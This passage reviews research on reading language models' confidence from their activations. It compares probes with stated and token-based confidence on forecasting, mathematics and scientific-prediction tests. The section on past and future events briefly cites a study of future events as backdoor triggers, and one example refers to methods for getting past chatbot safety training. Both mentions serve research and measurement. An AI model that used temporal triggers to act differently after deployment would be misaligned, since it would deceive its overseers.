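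When the reward was the score itself, calibration improved, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Guessing on hard questions brought little reward, since an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.1² = 0.01 on average. Adding the two rewards cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4% and gave the highest accuracy, with a score as good as under the score reward alone. The trained model's stated confidence was also better calibrated on trivia and exam questions.

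### The mathematics test

Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with recalibrated stated confidence on competition mathematics. They used the original Qwen3-8B and a copy that they trained with Ma and colleagues' method, which rewards reasoning and stated confidence separately. They trained the probes on answers to 3,999 problems from a standard training set and tested them on 580 answers to 145 problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the AIME. Each probe read the activations just before the model wrote its final answer.

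| | Original model | Model with trained confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| AUROC, best other readout | 0.752 | 0.865 |
| ECE, probe | 0.083 | 0.143 |
| ECE, best other readout | 0.270 | 0.125 |

Apart from the probe, the readout with the best AUROC was the token probability of the whole response, for both the original and the trained model. The best ECE among these other readouts came from recalibrated token probabilities on the original model and recalibrated stated confidence on the trained one. The probe ranked answers better than the other readouts on both models, but recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe on the trained model. The paper reports this ECE difference as 0.040, but the two scores are only 0.018 apart, so the size of the lead is unclear. Recalibrated stated confidence could also beat the probes on ECE on mathematics problems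 more like the training set.

This supports the suspicion that recalibration would shrink the probe's advantage on forecasting questions. It also shows that a probe can rank answers better than every other readout, which the forecasting test on the main model didn't show.

However, the mathematics test isn't a post-cutoff test. The competitions took place between 2023 and early 2025, before Qwen3's release in April 2025, so the model may have seen the problems and their solutions. The second version's training also included some of the problems used to train the probes.

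### Questions from other news sources

On questions from Sky Sports articles, the forecasting probe had an ECE of 0.064, against 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera articles, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178.

The probe stayed ahead, but its ECE on the Al Jazeera questions was three times that on the main test. The scale it learned from one set of questions carried over only partly. The Sky Sports prompts contained no retrieved articles, so they differed from the training prompts in format as well as subject.

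Stated confidence also ranked the Al Jazeera answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587, not far above chance. The researchers don't report the probe's AUROC on those questions, so it's unclear whether the probe ranked them better.

### Two general-purpose models

Eternis had trained the main model to forecast, so Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models without that training, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese developer Z.ai. They trained only the probes, using three answers to each of 3,945 questions. They used 193 other questions to choose each probe's layer and design, then tested it on ten answers to each of 296 of the original test questions. They also selected more relevant articles for the prompts.

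| | Eternis-Forecaster 8B | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Covariance, layer 21 | Mean, layer 28 | Attention, layer 18 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.756 | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.669 | 0.691 |
| ECE, probe | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.093 | 0.287 | 0.255 |

The differences in ECE are large, but again the researchers didn't recalibrate stated confidence. The differences in AUROC matter more because rescaling stated confidence wouldn't remove them. They are the study's best evidence that activations carry information about forecasts that isn't reflected in stated confidence.

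The researchers then checked whether the probes were just reading the model's conclusions. A response often contains a draft of the answer or probability before the final version, so the probe's input could include these drafts even though it stopped before the final answer. This leakage differs from temporal leakage because the model has no information about the outcome.

The GLM-4.7-Flash analysis included only the 423 of 2,960 answers whose reasoning contained no draft answer and whose stated confidence was usable. The probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so it may have had no real advantage. The GLM-4.5-Air analysis excluded responses that stated a probability partway through the reasoning, which left 1,747 answers. The probe's lead on these was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149.

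The second result is stronger, but the GLM-4.5-Air control, unlike the other, didn't remove draft answers. The probe may still have read some. Other controls support the result. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed near chance, and reasoning length didn't explain the GLM-4.5-Air probe's success.

All three probes had AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.783. The AUROC of stated confidence varied much more, and it matched the probe's only on the model that Eternis had trained to forecast. Forecasting training may have taught that model to state what a probe could already read from its activations, but the models and prompts also differ, so this comparison can't confirm it. Running the same experiment on Qwen3-8B before and after Eternis's training would be a better test.

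### Whether the outcomes came after each model's cutoff

The test questions resolved after the training cutoffs of some of these models, but it is unclear whether this is true for all of them. Chandak and colleagues report that 94 of the 302 questions resolved in May 2025, 85 in June, 76 in July and 47 in August.

Eternis-Forecaster 8B passes the check. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and the OpenForesight questions Eternis used for further training also ended in April. Chandak and colleagues found that the accuracy of the models they tested fell gradually from May to August, which fits the idea that events further from the cutoff are harder to forecast.

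GLM-4.5-Air probably passes. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, lists its knowledge cutoff as 31 December 2024, four months before the first test question resolved. But that date is from a third party, and stated cutoffs are sometimes several months too early. Z.ai released GLM-4.5, the larger model in the same family, on 28 July 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Made-in-Beijing' Large-Scale Model GLM-4.5 Released, Drawing Global Media Attention* (2025), so only the 47 August questions, and any from the last days of July, certainly resolved after the release.

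GLM-4.7-Flash was released on 19 January 2026, according to OpenRouter, nearly five months after the last test question resolved. For this to be a post-cutoff test, the model's training data would have to end before May 2025, more than eight months before its release. Sarfati and colleagues don't give a cutoff for either GLM model, and their leakage controls cover only the models' written reasoning. The GLM-4.7-Flash results therefore can't count as a post-cutoff test without further evidence.

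Remembered outcomes could raise the scores of both the probe and stated confidence, so it's hard to predict whether leakage would widen or narrow the gap between them.

The researchers could check this with questions they already have. For GLM-4.5-Air, they could compare the August questions with the earlier ones, though the result would be noisy with 47 questions. For GLM-4.7-Flash, they could use OpenForesight's 330 Al Jazeera questions from the first quarter of 2026, keeping only those that resolved after 19 January.

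### Confidence before the reasoning begins

Probes that read only the prompt, up to the token that opens the model's reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76 on Eternis-Forecaster 8B. This matched the chosen probe, which also read nearly all the reasoning.

All ten responses to a question share the same prompt, so a probe that reads only the prompt gives all ten the same score. Its AUROC therefore comes entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones.

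In a related experiment, researchers made a larger Eternis model, with 32 billion parameters, answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section. The immediate answer matched the most common answer after full reasoning on 67% of the test questions. Average stated confidence on each question was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

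This experiment also produced a token-based readout. The researchers took the eight most probable immediate answers, scaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and measured how widely the probability was spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches ln 8, or about 2.08, when all eight are equally likely. When the researchers split the questions into thirds by H, the model's accuracy after reasoning was 56% on the third with the lowest H, 39% on the middle third and 13% on the highest. Skipping reasoning on questions where H indicated that the model had already settled on an answer cut the generated tokens by 30% to 47%, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of full reasoning.

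The researchers used H to reduce computation and didn't compare it with the probe as a measure of confidence. H would be a useful comparison because it needs no labelled answers. Like the probe on the prompt, it gives one number per question.

In separate experiments, removing an influential news article often changed the model's forecast but not its written reasoning. The probe's readout followed the forecast more closely than the reasoning did.

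### When the articles contain the answer

The retrieved articles had a much larger effect on accuracy than reasoning did. The researchers used a language model to mark whether the articles in each prompt mentioned the right answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B got 86% to 94% of questions right when the articles mentioned the answer and 26% to 33% when they didn't, depending on the question set.

Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is good at picking the right answer from the possibilities it is given. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't show what effect the articles had. An article written before an event is more likely to mention the eventual outcome if that outcome was already the favourite or somebody had announced it, and those questions would have been easier even without the articles. An accuracy near 90% is very high for real forecasting, so many of these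 questions were probably close to settled when the articles appeared.

The questions fall into an easy group, where the articles name a likely answer, and a hard group, where they don't. A readout could gain some AUROC by detecting which group a question is in, so researchers should report AUROC separately for each group.

### What studies without probes have found

Other studies of forecasting questions have measured only stated or token-based confidence, the baseline a probe has to beat. They give some idea of how that baseline behaves on other models and subjects.

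In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without web search. They started with about 10,000 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, removed personal and trivial ones, and sampled 150, with 25 on each of six subjects. The models' accuracy was 84% to 88% on geopolitics but 40% to 56% on finance.

When the researchers added up to ten news snippets per question, some results improved and others got worse. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. One model correctly predicted that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, but with the snippets it misinterpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer to "no". Each subject had only 25 questions, so one question is worth four percentage points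 and smaller changes may be noise.

The study's calibration figures are hard to use. The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and a confidence, but the Brier formula treats the confidence as the probability of "yes". The models seem to have used the number in both senses. Asked whether a stock index would pass a certain level, one model answered "no" with 0.34, apparently meaning a 34% chance of "yes". Asked whether tariffs would pass 150%, one answered "no" with 0.85, apparently meaning it was 85% sure of "no".

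This may explain some strange scores. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. If its numbers were its confidence in its answers, and were all about the same, they would have to be around 0.34. The same problem may affect the ECE figures, but it doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) compared the two kinds of readout directly in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* and found little difference between them. They used 203 Metaculus questions to measure how six small open models changed their forecasts after reading a news item. One readout was the confidence the model stated on a scale of 1 to 10, and the other was the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

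The researchers then checked whether each readout moved in the same direction as the human forecasts (up, down or hardly at all). The best model agreed with the humans 35% of the time by stated confidence and 34% by token probability. Another model did better when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast. It agreed with the humans 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the researchers worked out the direction from its stated numbers.

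These scores measure agreement with human forecasters, so they don't show whether either readout matched the outcomes. The models' training cutoffs are also unpublished. Yuan and colleagues used only questions posted after October 2023, but the reasoning models in the test came out in January 2025, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok) to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about 24 hours before each one. The models could search the web, and they gave probabilities for a win by each team and for a draw.

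All four models were underconfident in the outcome they considered most likely. Their ECEs were 0.068 for Gemini, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for GPT-5.5 and 0.116 for Claude. Gemini had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score, so better calibration again did not mean more accurate probabilities overall. No model had a better Brier score than the betting market, although the best came within 0.002.

The underconfidence may reflect the tournament more than the models. Favourites won more often than the betting odds implied, with teams that the market gave about a 62% chance winning 78% of the time. The models' probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, so they had the same error. The four models also chose the same most likely outcome in 92% of the matches, so their scores are close to four measurements of one forecast.

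The number of matches is also too small to rank the models by calibration. If the forecasts were spread evenly over five bins, each bin would hold about 21 matches, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance. In the Lossfunk study, with 25 questions per subject over five bins, the ECE from chance alone would be about 0.16. Many of the ECE differences these studies report are no larger than that.

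## What a probe may be reading instead of confidence

A probe with an AUROC of 0.76 usually ranks right answers above wrong ones, but the score doesn't show what the probe detected. It could be any pattern in the activations that was more common in training when answers were right. As earlier sections described, the pattern may reflect the type of question or the presence of an article in the prompt that contains the answer. It may also reflect difficulty, dates or plausible wording, and each of these needs its own control.

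### Question difficulty

Models answer hard questions wrong more often, so a probe can score well just by recognising which questions are hard. This may explain why, on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a probe that read only the prompt ranked answers as well as the chosen probe.

Jan Kirin tested this explanation in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a small model called Ouro-RLTT. Each question was an artificial logic puzzle that gave some facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A program worked out the answers, and Kirin controlled the difficulty by choosing how many rules a proof had to apply.

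The probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Kirin included only responses that had not stated an answer by then. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything before the line marked as the final answer, and 56% of the usable responses to one set of questions had stated the correct conclusion by that point.

On an initial set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. But proof depth and prompt length alone, which don't require looking inside the model, reached 0.686.

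Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The baseline now included six facts about each question, including its length, proof depth and number of rules.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The activations added 0.053 to the stronger baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. They would have added 0.153 to token probabilities alone. The test included only 59 wrong answers, so the 0.053 gain could be zero or twice as large. It also depended on an arbitrary detail, how the software broke ties when it split the questions into groups for training and testing. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orderings.

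Comparing two responses to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong response, the probe gave the right one a higher readout 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Using the token probabilities and question facts instead gave 52%. The probe was therefore detecting something besides difficulty.

The probe may have detected that the model was about to settle on an answer too early, rather than how confident it was. Across all 237 such pairs in the larger set, the wrong response usually reached its final answer sooner than the right one. The probe picked the right response in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the others. The signal was also visible in the text, since a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right response in 75% of the 73 pairs.

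Kirin ran the timing check after seeing the main result, so the check is suggestive but not conclusive. The signal was also unclear elsewhere. The probe picked the right response in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics and 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the model, and both intervals included chance.

In the mathematics data, only 61% of responses counted as correct when each was limited to 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, the model was right in 94% of the responses that gave a readable answer. Many of the responses marked wrong under the shorter limit had been cut off before finishing, so a probe could also have scored well by predicting which responses would be long.

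Knowing that a question is hard still helps people decide whether to trust an answer, but they can often find that out without a probe. Sarfati and colleagues collected ten responses to each forecasting question, so researchers could make the same comparison with that data.

### Past and future events

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that probes could distinguish past events from events after a model's training cutoff with about 90% accuracy. A probe that detects only this difference can look like a measure of confidence when a test mixes older and newer questions.

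Suppose a model answers 100 questions about events before its cutoff and gets 90 right, then answers 100 about later events and gets 40 right. A probe labels 90% of each group correctly as past or future, and its mistakes have nothing to do with whether the answers are right. It will label 85 of the 130 right answers "past", but only 15 of the 70 wrong ones. Its AUROC is:

0.5 + (85/130 − 15/70)/2 = 0.72

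Within either group, its AUROC would be 0.5.

Using only post-cutoff questions removes most of the signal a probe could get from the timing of events. Some may remain, because models forecast the weeks after their cutoff better than later months. A probe that detected only how far away an event was would still do slightly better than chance. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe's scores on right and wrong answers only among questions that resolved in the same month.

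### Plausibility and statements the model could not have learned

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may learn to detect statements that sound typical. True statements of well-known facts tend to sound typical, but typicality is not a reliable sign of truth when a claim is plausible but wrong, or when the model knows nothing about it.

The consistency rule behind the CCS probe doesn't ensure that the probe reads confidence, because the property "most people believe this" satisfies the rule about as well as "this is true" does.

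*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes a more direct test called selectivity: a probe should not label a statement true or false if the model could not have learned which it is. To write such statements, the researchers generated names from the letter patterns of real ones, then searched for them to check that they didn't exist. One example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

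They trained several kinds of probe on true and false statements about real cities, medicines and words, using 16 open models. They also gave each probe a way to abstain. A method called conformal prediction compares a new statement's score with the scores of labelled examples and lists the labels that fit. The probe abstains unless exactly one label fits. A selective probe should abstain on nearly all the invented cities. These are some of the actual results, rounded to whole percentages:

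| Model | Probe design | Labelled true | Labelled false | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TTPD | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised PCA | 70% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TTPD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | TTPD | 98% | 2% | 1% |

TTPD and supervised PCA both find directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. All four probes correctly labelled 85% to 94% of the statements about real cities, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem.

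The two probe designs gave opposite labels to most statements about the invented cities, even on the same model. The TTPD probe's labels also flipped between the two versions of Gemma. No model knew anything about these cities, so the labels must reflect some other property that happened to separate true from false statements about real cities. That property could be how typical a statement sounds, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

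A readout of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe detected nothing relevant in the activations.

The researchers' own probe has a third class, "neither", trained on invented statements. It did much better than the two-class probes. But all the "neither" training examples contain made-up names, so the probe may partly detect unfamiliar spellings. The paper suggests using statements about events after the training cutoff as more natural examples, because they concern real people and places.

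Plausibility is less of a rival explanation for a probe's readouts on forecasting questions, because even a good forecaster has to judge how plausible each outcome is. The probe may still respond to how natural an answer sounds rather than how likely it is. To test for this, researchers could add questions with no guessable answer, such as who will be the next chief executive of an invented company, and check that the readouts are low.

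### Errors that the probe doesn't notice

A probe can be well calibrated overall and still miss most of a model's errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measured which errors a confidence probe misses, using 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

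They divided each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every wrong attempt, they restarted the model from many points along the way, 8 or 16 times per point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Let Vₜ be that success rate after step t, and T the last step. The best chance remaining at step t is:

V*ₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T)

The attempt becomes unrecoverable at the first step where V*ₜ is 0.1 or less. If restarts succeed at rates of 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0 at four successive points, that happens at the third point. The researchers used this to sort the errors into three kinds:

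- In a capability gap, the attempt is unrecoverable from the start.
- In a mid-course failure, the model has a chance until a particular step, such as one with a sign error, and none afterwards.
- In a near miss, restarting could still succeed even at the end.

The researchers trained the confidence probe on whether each final answer was right. They counted a wrong answer as a missed error if the probe's confidence was at least 0.5 at the end of the reasoning.

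| Kind of error | Share of the 8B model's errors | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Mid-course failure | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe was best at detecting errors that another attempt might fix, which were the rarest kind. On the 8B model, it missed about four in five of the other errors, although its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.024.

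These high miss rates are partly due to the base rate. The 8B model got about 83% of its attempts right, so a calibrated probe rarely gives a score below 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but would also flag more right answers.

The base rate doesn't explain why the probe missed some kinds of error more than others. Subhnil and colleagues compared the miss rates for mid-course failures and near misses, controlling for problem difficulty, attempt length, answer position and the best chance remaining at the start. The rates still differed by 12.5 percentage points on the 8B model. On the 4B model they differed by 3.7 points, below the 8 points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference worth counting.

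One possible explanation is that the activations in a near miss reflect some uncertainty between answers, while in a mid-course failure the model has settled on a wrong path. The experiment doesn't test this, but it would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that, on factual questions, errors caused by a strong association looked much like correct answers.

The activations contained some information about the kind of error. On the 8B model, the confidence probe gave a mid-course failure a higher readout than a near miss 76% of the time. A probe trained on the restart success rates did so only 40% of the time, so it more often gave the near miss the higher readout, which is the more useful order. That probe was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two probes also differed in more than their training labels, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference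 in order.

A technical fault weakens these results. The researchers recorded each step's activations before the step ended, and for about half of the attempts the "final" reading came from a step before the last one. The probe may have missed warning signs that appeared late in the reasoning.

Some unnoticed errors are unavoidable in forecasting, but researchers can look for a pattern in them by reporting miss rates separately for questions where every sampled answer was wrong and those where some were right.

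### Transfer to other kinds of question

A probe that reads confidence should keep working when the subject changes. The trivia probe from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked on other knowledge questions but failed on school mathematics. It read the activations from before the model began its answer, so it may have detected whether the model was familiar with the subject. Familiarity helps predict whether the model will recall a fact, but not whether it will make a mistake in a calculation.

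Despite this failure, activations may still contain signs of correctness in mathematics. The probes that Sarfati and colleagues trained on mathematics problems ranked answers well, but they read the activations after the reasoning, so they differed from the trivia probe in both subject and timing. Together, the two studies can't show whether one signal of confidence covers both recall and calculation.

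*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* ran a more controlled experiment, training a three-class probe on one set of statements and testing it on the others. The scores in the table are Matthews correlation coefficients, averaged over the 16 models, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
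| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe trained on word definitions did almost as well on cities as the probe trained on cities. The probe trained on cities lost much more when tested on word definitions. The researchers attribute this difference to the word definitions covering many topics and the city statements only one. All three sets contain short statements that relate two things, so even the good scores show transfer only between similar kinds of statements.

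A probe can also fail to transfer because it learned from a weak signal. Ouro-RLTT runs the same 48 layers four times on every token, and Kirin trained separate probes on each pass to pick the best of several finished answers. A probe trained on the first pass lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy when Kirin applied it to the fourth. At two of the three layers tested, though, a probe trained on the fourth pass did about as well on the first as one trained there. The simplest explanation is that the signal was the same throughout but too faint on the first pass for a probe to learn it accurately. The first result alone suggested that the model stored the information differently on each pass, so researchers should test transfer in both directions and compare the result with a probe trained on the new subject.

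Successful transfer rules out narrow cues, such as the vocabulary of one topic, but it doesn't prove that a probe reads confidence. Length and difficulty predict errors on many subjects, so a probe that reads them could also transfer well.

### Controls for a confidence probe

- Compare the probe with the strongest available classifier that uses no activations. On the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues gave such a classifier eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. Its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.81 for the probe. The lead of 0.036 was below the 0.05 that they had required in advance. A simpler classifier on the same features reached only 0.74, and the probe would have passed easily against that.
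- Check whether the activations add anything to the cheap features. The method of combining them matters. Kirin's earlier tests compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of cheap features, which left the cheap features with almost no weight. Compressing only the activations and adding the other features afterwards fixed this.
- Collect several responses to each question and compare right and wrong ones within the question. Keep all the responses to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. When Subhnil and colleagues split by response instead, 98% of the test responses shared a problem with the training data. The overall AUROC barely changed, but on the 4B model the gap in miss rates between mid-course failures and near misses rose from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points.
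- Match questions by date. Use only post-cutoff questions, and compare answers to questions that resolved in the same month.
- Test on new topics. Train the probe on several subjects, leave at least one out completely, and include a subject that requires calculation as well as ones that require recall. Report AUROC and ECE separately for the new subject, because a probe's ranking may carry over when its scale doesn't.

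## Using later-published findings as ground truth

People who want to use AI for research need to know whether its confidence is informative on research questions, and good results on elections and court hearings don't show that. Papers published after a model's training cutoff can supply suitable questions. Testers can describe an experiment from one of these papers, hide the reported result and ask the model to predict it.

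Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test models on published findings, and three of them use papers published after a cutoff. None trained a probe on a frozen model's activations, but they measure how well models' own confidence predicts whether their answers to research questions are correct. They also show how reliable published findings are as ground truth.

### Turning a paper into a question

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions that experts wrote about physics, biology and chemistry papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000. One question concerns two optical modulators, devices that encode a signal on a beam of light. The model reads how the researchers made the devices, how much light they used and what they measured over 16 minutes, then has to predict how many decibels one device drifted. It doesn't see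 the answer, which is about 8 dB. The source paper gave no margin of error, so the question writer accepted anything within 10%, from 7.2 to 8.8 dB.

About 28% of the questions ask for a number like this. Another 40% are multiple-choice, and the remaining 32% ask for a free-form answer, which Gemini 3 Pro marks against criteria the experts wrote. For example, one question asks what X-ray measurements will reveal about palladium oxide as a catalyst, and an answer passes if it states that the oxide plays no direct role. Marking the answers again with GPT-5.2 made no statistically significant difference. The researchers turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the papers.

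Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, automated the writing and covered 4,760 findings from January 2024 to March 2026. Most came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest from popular AI papers and benchmark leaderboards. GPT-4o split each abstract into the problem, the method and the result, and left out any names that the paper had introduced. It then wrote up to four kinds of question:

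- whether anyone will achieve the result by a given month (yes/no)
- which of four approaches will achieve it
- how to achieve it, as a free answer
- when it will become public

A second model, Grok-3, removed questions that didn't match the abstract or that nobody could check, which left 17,429. Journals often publish a finding months after its first preprint, so the researchers dated each finding by its earliest appearance across six databases and preprint servers.

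Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used comparisons within AI papers. The model reads descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and a list of benchmarks, then picks the method that wins on more of them. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method came out after 1 June 2024, which the researchers give as the cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

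The October 2026 study *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* takes its labels from three biological databases, which cover the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. It counts as supported if the activity rose by more than about 41% with an adjusted p-value below 0.05. The model sees up to 16 related results and states the probability that the hypothesis is supported. The databases were already public, so a model may have seen the result in training even though the prompt hides it. The study therefore tests how well models judge evidence, but it protects against memorised answers less well than a test that uses findings published after the model's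 cutoff.

### Do models know which of their predictions are right?

Sehwag and colleagues asked 15 models to give three ratings from 1 to 5 with each answer: their confidence in it, the difficulty of the question, and the feasibility of predicting the result without running the experiment. The study did not use token probabilities or activations. A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered the questions in their own subfields and gave the same ratings.

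| | Accuracy | Accuracy with background | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 27.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 16.6% | 20.3% | 4.7 |
| Human experts | 20.3% | 21.0% | 3.0 |

The questions are very hard. Guessing only on the multiple-choice questions would give about 10% to 13% accuracy overall. The "background" column gives results for prompts that also contained relevant earlier findings selected by the experts. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average across the models, but their confidence hardly changed.

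The experts were no more accurate than the best models, but their feasibility ratings were a much better guide to whether their answers were right. They got about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible right, and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

The researchers call this poor calibration, but a rating from 1 to 5 isn't a probability. The result is therefore mainly about discrimination, which rescaling can't fix. Stated confidence did better on the forecasting questions in Sarfati and colleagues' test, where it ranked answers much better than chance.

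The questions on which experts reached 80% accuracy can't have been more than a quarter of the test, because experts got only 20% right overall. Experts also have no training cutoff, and anyone who had already heard about a result would rate the question feasible and get it right.

Earlier experiments can also make a question feasible to answer. When asked for a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei, one expert answered 0.4 and cited a 2021 paper that had found a similar value in an earlier run of the same experiment. The expert rated the question very feasible, and the answer was at the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40.

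The models were also more accurate on the questions that the experts rated feasible. Some questions were easier to predict, and the models' own ratings did not reflect this. A probe might detect this difference, since probes on forecasting questions could distinguish easy questions from hard ones using only the prompt. Nobody has tried this on SciPredict.

Leakage is possible for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in November and December 2025 and may have been trained on some of the papers. Their accuracy is too low for them to have remembered many of the results.

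### Accuracy and confidence on either side of the cutoff

Wu and colleagues tested six models and split the findings by each model's stated cutoff. They asked each model for its confidence from 0 to 1. For a random sample of 500 findings, they also compared calibration before and after the cutoff. The table gives the results on multiple-choice questions without web search, where random guessing would score 25%.

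| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | August 2025 | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Findings before / after | 377 / 123 | 214 / 286 | 119 / 381 |
| Accuracy before / after | 85% / 82% | 77% / 72% | 67% / 57% |
| ECE before / after | 0.040 / 0.041 | 0.074 / 0.040 | 0.252 / 0.332 |
| Brier score before / after | 0.114 / 0.133 | 0.166 / 0.202 | 0.279 / 0.353 |

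All three models did slightly worse on later findings, but only DeepSeek R1 became clearly worse calibrated. GPT-5.4's ECE of 0.041 after the cutoff is about as low as a test of roughly 100 questions can measure. So on this type of question, the stated confidence of two leading models matched their accuracy well, including on findings they probably hadn't seen.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data may extend past its cutoff. If it runs five months past, as Claude Haiku 4.5's does, some findings from the first half of 2025 were published before the training data ended.

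These multiple-choice questions are also easier than SciPredict's in that they state the result and ask which method will produce it, so the model never has to predict whether an experiment will work.

No model did much better than chance on the yes/no questions. Accuracy on findings after the cutoff ranged from 45% to 53%, and always answering "no" would have scored 57% on the full set of yes/no questions. On that full set, the models' average confidence ranged from 56% to 76%, and their expected calibration error ranged from 0.20 to 0.31. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason well about science and still be poor at forecasting it, but problems with the yes/no labels may account for part of the failure.

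### Training models on research outcomes

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of AI methods to name the winner in each pair, and gave it a search agent limited to papers from before June 2024. Its accuracy on newer pairs rose from 52% to 77%. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning gave only 48%.

The scoring was stricter than the researchers suggest when they describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the two methods swapped, and the researchers counted the pair as wrong if the two choices disagreed. Flipping a coin each time would score 25%, and always choosing whichever method came first would score 0%. A score of 52% could mean, for example, that a model was consistent on 70% of the pairs and right on three-quarters of those.

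The comparison with people is less certain. On 45 pairs from language-processing research, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts per pair got 22 right (48.9%). Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact gave 27 right.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 research ideas that had never appeared online, using results from experiments run for an earlier study of AI-generated ideas. The system picked the better idea 63.6% of the time. Even if the 35 ideas gave 35 independent comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 80%, so this result is encouraging but weak.

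The study measured only whether the choices were right. It could easily have added a confidence readout by using the probability of the token that named the winner.

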